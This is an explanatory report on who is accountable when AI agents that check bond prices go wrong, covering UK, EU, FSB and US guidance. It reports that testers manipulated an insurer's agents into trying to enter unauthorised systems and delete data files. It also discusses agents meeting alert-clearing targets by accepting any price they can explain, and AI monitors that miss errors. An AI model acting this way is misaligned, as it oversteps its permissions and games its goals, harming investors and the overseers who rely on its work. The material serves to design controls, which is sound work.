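Only the firm has substantial exposure to both the regulator and investors. Among the individuals, the head of valuation may have more to explain than the analyst, because the lack of a second current price was a foreseeable problem and an approval trigger could have dealt with it. The control function's position depends on what it had agreed to do. If its job was to get independent quotes for a sample of cleared prices, its staff cannot blame the agent for their failure to get them.

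Liability to investors is smaller than the 900,000 valuation error because the fund still owns the bond. The unit price was 0.9 per cent too low, so if investors withdrew units worth 2 million that day, they received 18,000 too little. If others invested 1 million, they got units worth about 9,000 more than they paid. The total to put right is therefore about 27,000, and it grows each day the price stays wrong. UK fund managers commonly treat an error of 0.5 per cent of the unit price as large enough to require compensation, so this one would qualify.

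A private investor who loses money because a firm broke an FCA rule can usually sue the firm under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Professional investors generally have to rely on their contract or the law of negligence. In either case, it makes little difference to the investor whether a person or an agent approved the price.

The fund manager might then try to recover its costs from vendor A. Data contracts commonly exclude any promise that prices are accurate, and they often cap the vendor's liability at an amount based on its fees. English courts can strike out unreasonable exclusions in standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for commercial parties who could have negotiated. Vendor A would also argue that the manager caused its own loss, because its range check flagged the error but its agent and analyst then let it through. An accurate audit log would support this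 argument.

A claim against the company that sold the agent may fail if the contract doesn't specify how accurate the agent must be, because one wrong conclusion may not breach it. A buyer with enough bargaining power could insist on a maximum error rate and on notice before the seller changes the underlying model. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes a related concern about agents that act for consumers. A firm that cannot tell who would bear a loss from another company's agent will probably require human confirmation at every step. A fund manager might do the same with a vendor's validation agent, although that would remove much of the time saving.

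The developer of the underlying AI model is even harder to hold liable. It may have no contract with the fund manager, and English law rarely allows negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility to the claimant. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury, property damage and loss of data, so a fund's valuation loss would fall outside it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

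UK regulators have some power over important technology suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and Parliament's Treasury Committee wants it to designate the major AI and cloud providers. But Mills explains that this regime adds to firms' own responsibilities and doesn't replace them. It concerns the resilience of services that many firms share, so it would be a poor way to deal with an error in a single bond price.

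### Whether an accountable person always exists

Most of the industry believes that existing law already makes someone accountable. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that firms and other respondents to a UK discussion paper on AI said the senior managers regime and existing governance were sufficient. Three years later, Mills found no firm that wanted the accountability model to change. Firms have an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, but the regime they would rather keep makes their own executives personally liable.

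The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the opposing argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns while operating changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict it. Neither then meets this condition, even if the machine does harm. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

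Many validation agents do not fit this description, because their underlying model stays fixed between updates. Their individual conclusions can still be unpredictable, though that is not enough for Matthias's argument. Nobody could have known that the agent would accept 89.40 on that day, but the firm could have known that the agent sometimes accepted prices without a current second source. Tests would have shown roughly how often. Employers cannot predict every mistake their staff will make either, and few people think this excuses them from supervising.

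Matthias's argument works better for sudden changes. Suppose the developer updates the model overnight, and an agent that had passed every test starts adding accrued interest to prices that should exclude it. The firm is still liable for the wrong valuations, but perhaps nobody there is at fault on the first day. By the end of the second week, someone should have noticed. If there is a responsibility gap, it probably lasts until a competent monitor would have caught the change.

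Mills argues that personal accountability may stop firms from treating fines as just another cost in a race to adopt AI. If so, holding the firm liable may not be enough, because penalties deter less when no individual is culpable. This problem is much older than AI agents, though, and none of Citigroup's or JPMorgan's penalties in 2024 was imposed on a named manager.

Mills takes a position in between. He ranks uses of AI by how much people delegate, from an "operator" who uses AI as a tool to an "observer" who only monitors it. He thinks the senior managers regime works well as long as AI at most recommends and a person decides. It becomes harder to apply when AI prepares an action and a person authorises it (human in the loop). The main difficulty arises when AI acts and a person monitors it (human on the loop), because meaningful control is then hard to prove.

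In price checks, a recommendation is hard to distinguish from an action awaiting approval. An analyst who reads "clear this alert" and clicks "accept" could be following the agent's recommendation or approving its action, so a firm should not rely much on the label.

Mills describes accountability as clear even at the highest level of autonomy, though harder to exercise. Elsewhere he acknowledges that a regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice for an AI system's outcomes. Both statements can be right, because a firm's organisation chart can name someone for every activity even if that person has little control over the agent. He cites *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish who is culpable from who can explain what happened. A fund manager could blame its head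 of valuation for the bond price but be unable to explain the agent's conclusion because the log recorded too little.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She compared them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Many accounts nevertheless blamed the operators.

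An analyst who approves an agent's conclusions could easily end up in this position. Reviewing 400 conclusions in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each, and the agent has supplied a plausible news story with this one. The analyst's name then appears in the log next to 89.40.

UK conduct rules offer the analyst some protection. Addleshaw Goddard points to the FCA's guidance on personal culpability, under which it matters whether someone's conduct fell below what was reasonable in the circumstances. Having only 72 seconds per alert is a relevant circumstance, and it should lead the regulator to look at whoever set the workload. But the guidance applies to the regulator's decisions and does not stop an employer from dismissing the analyst.

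Making a senior manager responsible may simply move the crumple zone to that manager. Mills writes that firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes even where they do not directly control how a model behaves or changes. This is largely correct for firms, but it is too broad for individuals if "accountable" means liable, because the duty of responsibility depends on what the manager could reasonably have done. That limit is the best answer to Elish's concern as it applies to senior managers, but it works only if people know roughly what the regulator considers reasonable.

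### The 2026 debate about reasonable steps

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and it apparently received evidence that worries about personal liability were slowing adoption. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported that the committee also criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach.

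The FCA thinks it is reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of the systems they are accountable for, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). It disagrees with those in the industry who consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, supported the existing framework but asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight" in important retail uses, Brusnahan reported in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*.

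These positions may conflict less than they appear to, because there is more than one way to understand a system. A senior manager cannot trace how a neural network produced the word "downgrade", and neither can most engineers. But a manager can learn what data the agent receives, which alerts it gets wrong and what happens when a vendor's feed is out of date. It seems fair to expect a manager who lets the agent set prices to know these things.

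Addleshaw Goddard objects that detailed checks may be unrealistic when a tool is proprietary. This is true of checks on the tool's internal workings, but a firm can still test the agent with records it knows to be wrong. If a vendor refused to allow even that, a reasonable manager might decide not to buy the product.

The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to seek information and expertise where needed, and to treat human oversight as more than box-ticking. The FCA also found that some firms had introduced AI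 tools before deciding who could challenge or escalate the tools' decisions.

This helps the manager in the bond example somewhat, since buying the agent first and choosing approval triggers later would look bad. But the manager would still not know whether to have people recheck one in a hundred cleared prices or one in five. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained a month later that the FCA's findings did little to clarify its expectations. The FCA has good reason not to set a number, since the right sample for a government bond fund would be too small for a fund full of rarely traded debt. It could still publish worked examples, with error rates and staffing levels, of what it would and would not accept.

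A change in the law is unlikely to settle the question soon. FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi told the Treasury Committee in October that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A bill before Parliament would remove some of the more prescriptive parts of the senior managers regime from the 2000 Act. In July, when the bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords, Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) described it without any sign that the reasonable steps test would change.

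For now, older cases about failed IT projects are probably a manager's best guide. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly during a move to a new computer system. He had relied too heavily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's accuracy figures for a validation agent without testing them could face much the same criticism.

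## What securities regulators and the Financial Stability Board expect

Regulators' guidance on AI is a starting point for managers who want to know which steps regulators consider reasonable. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has published some of the most detailed guidance on agents. The final version of its *Sound Practices*, which replaced the June draft on 15 October 2026, contains 12 practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Four concern how a firm governs AI as a whole. The other eight concern individual uses of AI, including data, testing, human oversight and outside suppliers.

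### The legal status of the guidance

A firm would not break any rule simply by ignoring the FSB's 12 practices, because under the FSB's charter its decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. When it opened the consultation in June, the FSB (2026) called the practices a "menu" and said it wanted to help boards and senior managers.

The practices could still be used against the fund manager. If its agent cleared a run of wrong prices, the FCA would have to show what a reasonable senior manager would have done, and a public document that recommends approval triggers would be useful evidence. CNA reported that the FSB "strongly encouraged" boards to refer even to the draft, so a director could not easily dismiss the final version as meant only for engineers. National supervisors also helped write the practices and will probably ask firms about them. Ho Hern Shin, who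 led the work on AI, is a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (FSB, 2026).

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international body for securities regulators, published an AI toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. The toolkit puts no duty on firms, but it may influence what inspectors ask to see. IOSCO's 2021 guidance, which is also non-binding, is more direct about firms because it describes the conduct that regulators should expect from brokers and asset managers that use AI.

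FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, discusses AI agents in its December 2025 annual oversight report. Neither that report nor the FCA's October collection of good and poor practice creates new requirements, but both regulators enforce binding rules, such as FINRA's Rule 3110 on supervision. A brokerage that ignores the report's questions about agents might not have a good answer if FINRA asks how it supervises one.

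In a 2024 statement on AI in investment services for retail clients, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reminded firms that their management bodies are responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. A fund's nightly check of bond prices is largely outside the statement's scope, but a broker's use of the same prices to tell retail clients what their portfolios are worth would be closer to that scope.

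### Data quality and testing

The FSB's data governance practice covers the data a firm uses to train, test and run its AI. Firms should make sure these data are accurate, complete, consistent, reliable and secure, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

This practice is harder to apply to a validation agent than to most AI systems. A firm that uses AI to summarise research can check the documents before giving them to the system. A validation agent receives records because they may be wrong, so the firm can't guarantee clean input. The sensible reading is that the practice applies most strictly to the evidence the agent uses to judge a record.

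For the bond in the earlier example, that evidence was vendor B's price, the price on file and a news headline. To test completeness, a firm would check that the agent had received every vendor's quote for the day. To test consistency, it would check that both vendors quoted prices without accrued interest, since otherwise two correct prices could differ by a point or more. Reliability depends partly on whether the vendors got their quotes from the same dealer. The firm could run all these tests without AI, before the agent opened its first alert.

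An agent that searches the news to check prices reads text written by strangers, and some of that text could contain instructions aimed at the agent. DIGIT reports that the FSB's final report includes a case from a large life insurer. During testing, people could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A test at an insurer is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in a valuation team, but it is a good reason to limit what a validation agent can change. If the agent can only propose a correction, and separate software writes it to the price history, a manipulated agent can't erase the records that the risk team depends on.

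Under the practice on performance, firms should test AI before they use it and monitor it afterwards, with more effort where the risk is greater. In a presentation on the June draft, the FSB places these tasks in a seven-stage life cycle that includes verification before deployment and monitoring during operation. It adds that no single life cycle suits every use.

To test a validation agent, a firm needs at least some records for which it knows the right answer independently, either because a later trade showed whether the price was right or because someone inserted an error on purpose. Comparing the agent's conclusions with the analysts' on last year's alerts is not enough, because the analysts made mistakes too. If the agent agrees with them 97 per cent of the time, some of the agreement may be bad prices that both accepted, and some of the disagreement may be errors that only the agent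 found.

IOSCO's 2021 guidance adds that firms should test algorithms away from live systems and under stressed market conditions. Testing under stress is particularly useful for agents that validate prices. In March 2020 many large price moves were real, so an agent that had learned to treat a 9 per cent fall as a typing error would have rejected correct prices. An agent that had learned to accept any move it could match to a news story would have found a story for every bond, and so accepted the few prices with swapped digits.

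Firms also have to test the system again when it changes. FINRA's December 2025 report describes firms that record which model version they used and when. Keeping this record takes little effort, and if an update introduces an error, the firm can use it to find every price the new model handled. Without the record, the firm may have to recheck several months of valuations.

### When an agent has to ask a person

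The FSB's final text ties the amount of human oversight to how important and risky a use of AI is, and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is, according to InfoCom. CNA reports that the FSB considers more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses. The FSB added this point after the consultation, along with the recommendation that firms set risk-based triggers for human approval.

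Two agents in the same department can need different levels of oversight under these factors. One might confirm that a government bond's price hasn't changed when four vendors agree on it. Its task is narrow, a person can check its reasoning at a glance, and an error would probably be small. Another might choose a price for a corporate bond that last traded two weeks ago. It decides what to search for, and an analyst would need half an hour to check its explanation properly. The firm could reasonably let the first agent clear alerts on its own and make the second ask for approval quite often.

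The June draft gave more specific advice on agents that carry out financial transactions. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, firms should consider human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) above certain thresholds, limits on direct access to payment systems, and audit trails. Banks have used similar controls on human staff for decades.

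Monetary thresholds carry over to data only partly, because data corrections, unlike payments, often have no amount. If an agent changes one field in a derivative's classification, the firm may wrongly stop reporting all trades in that contract. A threshold in pounds would never stop this correction, because it has no cash value. For instrument details, a better trigger would be the number of trades or reports that depend on the field.

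Even for prices, an approval threshold for individual changes can miss a large total error. Suppose a fund requires approval for any change worth more than 100,000, and an agent accepts wrong prices from the same vendor on 40 bonds, each misstating the fund's value by 30,000. No single error reaches the threshold, but together they misstate the fund's value by 1.2 million. The fund also needs a daily limit on the total effect of the agent's conclusions, and perhaps limits for each vendor or issuer.

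The firm also has to decide what checks whether a trigger applies. If the agent does this itself, the same mistake can produce the wrong price and switch off the safeguard. An agent that mistook vendor B's old price for a current one would conclude that it had a second source and didn't need to ask. Ordinary software that compares the price's date with today's date would not make this mistake.

Someone must answer when the agent escalates a question, and the system needs a default if no analyst replies before the fund's deadline. The usual default is to carry forward yesterday's price, even though that price is wrong when a bond really has collapsed. A firm could choose a default for each kind of trigger, or pay for someone to be on duty. Citigroup sent emails to a covering desk that did not reply, which shows that an escalation may not reach anyone.

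DIGIT reports that the FSB also names deskilling as a risk. Deskilling could weaken approval triggers over time. An analyst who checks 50 prices a day learns what a normal price looks like. If an agent handles the easy alerts and passes on only the two hardest each week, the analyst has to judge harder cases with less practice. Firms could give analysts a regular share of ordinary alerts to investigate from scratch, which would also provide an independent check on the agent.

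Some market data move too fast for a person to approve each value before it is used. In 2023 the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) reported that the trading firms it studied used machine learning in 80 to 100 per cent of their trading algorithms. Such an algorithm can act on a wrong quote long before a person could read an alert about it. People therefore have to set the limits within which the algorithm may trade before it runs, and they need a way to stop it afterwards. An AI agent that takes 30 seconds to investigate a quote is also too slow to check it before the algorithm trades, but firms could still use one to investigate why a feed keeps producing bad quotes.

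### The "synthetic employees" advice

In its June draft, the FSB also said that as agents spread through a firm, the firm might need to adapt its human resources controls to treat them as "synthetic employees". The FSB later dropped this idea. TechInformed interpreted it as mainly about an agent's identity, its access rights and who is responsible for it.

Some of that is sound. A validation agent should have its own login, so that the audit log shows which corrections it made and which an analyst made. It should have access only to the systems it needs and lose that access when the firm retires it. A new member of staff would also work under close supervision at first and earn more freedom later.

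Managers can infer too much from an agent's good record. A manager who has watched a new analyst handle 200 difficult prices well can reasonably trust the analyst with a slightly different one, because the analyst probably understands why a price matters and is likely to stop and ask when something looks odd. An agent with the same record may have relied on a shortcut that worked 200 times, such as accepting any price that came with a news story, and the manager could not tell from the record whether it had.

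The FSB removed the comparison of AI agents with staff from its final text and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to CNA. This change suggests that the FSB considered the comparison misleading. The FSB said it had strengthened its advice on agents because of comments on the draft, growing interest among firms, and the particular risks and controls that agents involve.

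For price checks, the warning about goals is the more practical of the two. Suppose a firm tells its agent to resolve as many alerts as possible before the valuation deadline. The agent could meet that target by accepting any price it can explain, which is faster than finding the right one. A tired analyst might do the same, though most would know that the manager didn't want this. FINRA makes a related point about agents with badly designed reward functions (the measures they learn to maximise). It would be safer to instruct the agent to find evidence against the disputed price, and to count an escalation as a good result when the evidence is thin.

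If a firm replaces 20 analysts, who make different mistakes, with 20 copies of one agent, the copies are all likely to make the same mistake on the same day. A manager who thinks of the copies as a team may mistake their agreement for 20 independent opinions.

### AI systems that monitor agents

According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the Board's June draft noted that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The draft concluded that people may sometimes need another AI agent to monitor those steps.

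The draft identified six ways to oversee AI. The most hands-on, which it illustrated with a case study, was to have a person approve every rule before the firm used it. For agents, the draft favoured "human-in-command", in which people set an agent's degree of autonomy and what it may not do, but leave individual decisions to the agent. According to the draft, firms would probably also need "AI-in-the-loop" monitoring as the number of agents grew, with an AI system alerting people when an agent breached a performance measure or its behaviour drifted.

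A firm can combine this with the final text's approval triggers, although the two seem to conflict. The head of valuation who sets the triggers is in command of the agent, and an analyst who responds to one is in the loop for that price. But the triggers prevent a firm from using human-in-command as an excuse for never looking at the agent's conclusions.

One kind of monitoring tracks statistics about the agent's work, such as the share of alerts it clears or the number of sources it consults. Simple software can do this well. If an agent used to consult four sources for each price and now consults two, someone should find out why. This monitoring would not have caught the single wrong bond price, but it might have caught an agent that had begun to make the same mistake every day.

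Alternatively, a second AI model can read the first one's reasoning and decide whether it is sound, which is known as "AI as a judge". This is cheap and can cover every conclusion, but it works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

Suppose an agent reaches 100 wrong conclusions in a month, and the judge caught 80 per cent of the errors in a test. The firm might expect 20 errors to go undetected. Now suppose 60 of the 100 errors involve bonds with no second current price, and the judge sees only the evidence the agent collected. It might catch only 10 per cent of those 60, or 6, and 80 per cent of the other 40, or 32. That leaves 62 undetected errors, about three times what the firm expected. A test based mainly on simple typing errors would not have revealed the problem.

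The judge will also reject some correct conclusions. If the agent got 1,900 others right and the judge wrongly questions 5 per cent of them, the analysts receive 95 false alarms along with the 38 real errors. Reviewing those is still far less work than reviewing all 2,000, so the judge is useful, but it can't replace a check that uses different evidence.

For the bond, a good judge would need access to the issuer's other bonds or a dealer's quote. Using a different AI model would help a little, but two models that both read "rating agency cuts issuer" and see a lower price may well agree. It would probably help more to have the judge reach its own conclusion from the two vendors' prices before it sees the agent's explanation.

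Passing work from one AI system to another creates a further risk. Ramasamy, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, argued that the unit of risk is the hand-off between agents, not the model, because information gets lost there and accountability becomes unclear. He added that banks usually list, test and assign owners to their models one at a time, so problems that arise between models don't clearly fall under any one model's tests or owner.

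The argument fits price checking well. One agent might collect prices, a second investigate them and a third write the result to the fund's records. Suppose the first receives 98.35 from vendor B with yesterday's date but passes on only the number. The second then treats two prices as current, and may reject a genuine fall or average the two. Each agent could pass its own tests, but a firm would find the fault by following one price through all three. The expert at Citigroup similarly recognised that nobody had tested how an order moved across systems. Someone also needs to be responsible for the hand-off, most obviously whoever is responsible for the final price.

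"Not the model" goes a little too far, since the agent in the bond example failed without any hand-off. But Ramasamy is right that a list of approved models would be a poor guide to how the whole process behaves.

### Owners, records and suppliers

Guidance from different bodies is fairly consistent on the more administrative questions and differs mainly in emphasis. IOSCO's 2021 guidance focuses on senior people and the approval of systems, while FINRA's report gives more attention to recording what an agent does.

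| | FSB, 2026 | IOSCO, 2021 | FINRA, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Clear responsibilities for AI | Designated senior managers | Formal review and approval of AI uses |
| Human approval | Triggers based on risk | A senior person signs off the first use and major updates | Firms should consider where to put a human in the loop |
| Logging | Reasoning, data, tools and outcomes (June draft) | A documented governance framework | Prompts, outputs, model versions and agents' actions |
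| Testing | Before and during use, in proportion to risk | Continuous, and separate from live systems before deployment | Accuracy, reliability, integrity and privacy |
| Vendor control | Performance, transparency, data quality and continuity | Contracts with performance indicators and remedies | Supervision of outsourced work |

A fund manager could meet most of these expectations with one set of arrangements. The head of valuation would own the agent, and a senior manager would approve its first use and any change of model. A log would record the agent's searches as well as its conclusions. This is particularly important for agents because, according to FINRA's report, multi-step reasoning tasks can make results hard to trace.

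The Financial Stability Board wants firms to consider an AI provider's performance, transparency and data quality, how many other firms depend on it, and how they would operate without it. A few companies supply most of the leading AI models, and a small fund manager can't do much about that. But it can find out whether its data vendor and its validation agent use the same model. If the vendor used that model to estimate a bond's price and the agent uses it to check the estimate, the two will probably agree too often.

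The firm should also plan for times when the agent is unavailable. If a supplier has an outage or withdraws a model, a valuation team that has cut its analysts from ten to three can't check every price by hand. It might rank its holdings in advance so that the three analysts can focus on the prices that most affect the fund.

Under the FSB's practice on explainability, firms should use more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or else consider compensating controls, InfoCom reports. A fixed 5 per cent limit is easy to explain, but nobody can fully explain how an agent weighed a headline. A firm could still use the agent but require an independent price before the agent clears a large move, which would reduce how much depends on reasoning the firm can't fully explain.

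### Objections from industry and from critics

Banking associations, insurers' groups, AI specialists and individuals responded to the consultation (FSB, 2026). Most of the disagreement relevant to validation agents is about how specific the practices should be.

The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks, argued that regulators should not turn the FSB's practices or case studies into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). It broadly agreed with the FSB draft's account of benefits and risks, and welcomed the recognition that not adopting AI can itself be risky, a point the FSB kept in its final report. JPMorgan Chase also supported practices that focus on outcomes and are proportionate to how a firm uses AI.

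The worry about case studies is reasonable, because an inspector who had read about the firm that approves every rule before use might expect the same of every firm. A fund manager that sets a separate price limit for each of 5,000 bonds and updates the limits weekly would then need someone to approve 5,000 rules a week, or about 1,000 each working day. That person would soon approve them in bulk, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed the soft warnings with one click, and the firm would have a record of human approval that involved almost no human judgement.

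General practices also have a drawback, as JPMorgan's history shows. The bank's general duty to supervise its trading did not prevent the gap in its surveillance data. A short, rather prescriptive rule requiring firms to count the messages on every feed would probably have exposed the gap years earlier.

It may be best for regulators to prescribe some checks and be flexible about others. Counting messages takes little effort and means the same thing at every firm, so there is little reason to leave it to judgement. The share of cleared prices that people should recheck depends on what a fund holds, so a single figure would be wrong for most funds. The FSB's approval triggers could be partly prescribed. A regulator could require every validation agent to have them, and require that the agent can't change them, without fixing the amounts.

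Others wanted the FSB to say more. Devin, another individual respondent, asked whether it should specify what evidence a firm needs to treat an important AI-assisted decision as defensible. A firm could have good arrangements in every area the draft covered, including governance, data quality and human oversight, and still not know whether a particular conclusion was good enough.

For price checks, such a standard might allow an agent to clear a large move only if the log contains a same-day price from a source independent of the disputed one. Under that standard, clearing 89.40 was indefensible, whatever the bond turned out to be worth. An analyst could also check more in 72 seconds, because looking for one specific item in a log is much quicker than assessing an argument.

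Many bonds never have a second price from the same day. A strict standard that required one would send all of them to a person, who would often have no better evidence than the agent. The FSB would then have to say what other evidence counts, perhaps prices of similar bonds or a dealer's indicative quote, and would soon need to write detailed valuation guidance. This is a fair reason for the FSB, whose international mandate covers banks, insurers and funds, to leave the matter alone, but a weaker one for a securities regulator, which already has valuation rules and staff who know the bond market.

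## What bank supervisors expect of models and risk data

Securities regulators mostly care whether a price is right. Bank supervisors also look at the tools that produce or check the price, and at the risk figures a bank calculates from it. Their guidance on both is older than AI agents. US supervisors published guidance on models in 2011, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, published principles on risk data in 2013.

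### How model risk management works

In banking, a model is roughly a method that uses statistics or economic theory to turn data into an estimate. Banks test, approve and monitor their models under a set of practices called model risk management. They apply it mainly to models for tasks like credit scoring and estimating trading losses, but most of it also suits a tool that judges prices.

A bank starts with an inventory, which lists its models and what it needs to know about the risk of each. The entry for a validation agent should list its instructions, tools and data feeds as well as the underlying AI model, because the agent's conclusions depend on all of them. It should also record where the prices go next, because an error matters more in a margin call (a demand for collateral from a trading partner) than in a chart for a research note. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance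 on Model Risk Management*, the current US text, a model's materiality similarly depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on it.

The next step is model validation, usually by staff who did not build the model. One standard method, outcomes analysis, compares the model's output with what later happened. A bond price can be compared with a trade soon afterwards, but the bonds that trade are a biased sample. Say an agent clears 1,000 prices, and 300 of the bonds trade within a day or so. Six of those 300 prices turn out to be wrong, or 2 per cent. The other 700 bonds don't trade, and the agent had the least evidence for their prices. If 7 per cent of those prices are wrong, that adds 49 errors, and the true error rate across all 1,000 is 5.5 per cent. The validator therefore needs dealer quotes for a sample of the 700, even though a quote is weaker evidence than a trade.

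The US agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Standing is easy to neglect. Citigroup's auditors had raised the problem of unmonitored overrides 21 months before the mistaken order. A risk analyst who finds that an agent clears prices without a second source should be able to have that permission removed the same day, because a memo alone is a weak control.

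Finally, the bank monitors the model for as long as it uses it, because markets and data change. In urgent cases, the Federal Reserve text also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. For example, a new validation agent could propose conclusions for a few months without being able to release a price. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor won't share its code.

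### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced the 2011 guidance, which bankers knew as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, also replaced a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also withdrew the agency's booklet for examiners on the subject.

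The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. But under a footnote, the agencies can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that skips validation therefore wouldn't face action for that alone, but it could if wrong prices then distort its capital figures.

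Another footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI (which produces text and other content) from the guidance because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls over any tool the guidance doesn't cover. So the bank still has to control the agent, but it must work out for itself which controls are adequate.

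### A detector inside the guidance and an agent outside it

Because of the exclusion, the guidance covers only part of a single price check. If a bank had held the bond from the earlier example, the check would be divided as follows.

| Part of the check | What it did with the bond | Does the April guidance cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5 per cent limit | Raised an alert at 89.40 | No, because it is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
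| Statistical outlier detector | Gave the fall an extreme score | Probably |
| Estimate from similar bonds | Suggested a price near 98 | Yes |
| Validation agent | Cleared 89.40 | No, because agentic AI is out of scope |
| Risk model that uses the price | Added 89.40 to its price history | Yes |

The detector probably counts as a model, but this is not certain because the agencies define a model as a "complex" quantitative method and exclude simple arithmetic. A spreadsheet that divides a price change by its standard deviation may not qualify, but a detector that learns normal behaviour from thousands of bonds almost certainly does.

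A bank could follow the guidance in full and still misjudge how well it catches bad prices. Suppose its detector flags 95 out of 100 bad prices in a test, so the validation report gives a detection rate of 95 per cent. If the agent then investigates those 95 alerts and wrongly clears 20, the bank stops 75 bad prices and misses 25, five times as many as the report implies. The report is accurate about the detector, but the prices that reach a fund or risk model also depend on which alerts the agent clears.

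A fair test would also count the agent's correct decisions. If the detector raises 1,000 false alarms along with the 95 correct ones, and the agent clears 950 of the false ones, it saves the analysts a great deal of work. The bank can weigh that saving against the 20 extra misses only if it tests the detector and the agent together.

The guidance can bring the agent under review indirectly, because the risk model is in scope and testing a model may include a critical assessment of its data and inputs. Whoever validates the risk model can ask how 89.40 got into the price history and trace it to the agent. The agencies also recommend looking at dependencies among models and at their reliance on common data. But the agent will come under review this way only if validators trace the data back to its source, and many will have enough to do with the risk model itself.

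If a bank replaced its detector with a language model that it asks whether each price looks wrong, the new tool would fall outside the guidance, even though it would be harder to validate than the old one. The bank would gain little legally from the switch, because the guidance isn't enforceable. The practical risk is that the tool would drop off the bank's inventory, and therefore off the validation team's list of work.

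### What US examiners ask about agents

Examiners were asking banks about agents before they had a published framework for doing so. In October 2026, two people told Reuters that the three agencies wanted to know what limits banks place on agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether banks can audit the agents' decisions, and how banks could shut an agent down. The agencies declined to comment, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

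On 4 November the OCC published a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), containing a framework for its own examiners. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) says the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, which were left out in April. Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

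The four illustrative risk tiers in the OCC's framework range from tools under full human control to partly or fully autonomous tools with a high impact on consumers or finances. Examiners may also consider whether an action can be reversed and traced, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

A validation agent's tier on such a scale should depend on what the bank does with the price, and how soon. The agent is easy to place too low because it moves no money and talks to no customers, and someone can usually correct a wrong price. But if the bank has already demanded collateral based on a price of 89.40, a trading partner may have sold other assets to pay, and correcting the price doesn't undo those sales.

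Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, highlights two points that apply directly to price checks. The first is that reviewers need enough information and authority, and a practical chance to intervene. An analyst with 72 seconds per alert may have the authority but too little time to use it. The second is that a single validation may not be enough for a system that can give different answers to the same question, or whose behaviour changes with a new prompt or a supplier's update. A bank could run the bond alert 50 times to see whether the answer varies. If the agent clears 89.40 in 10 of the runs, one successful test would have shown very little about its reliability.

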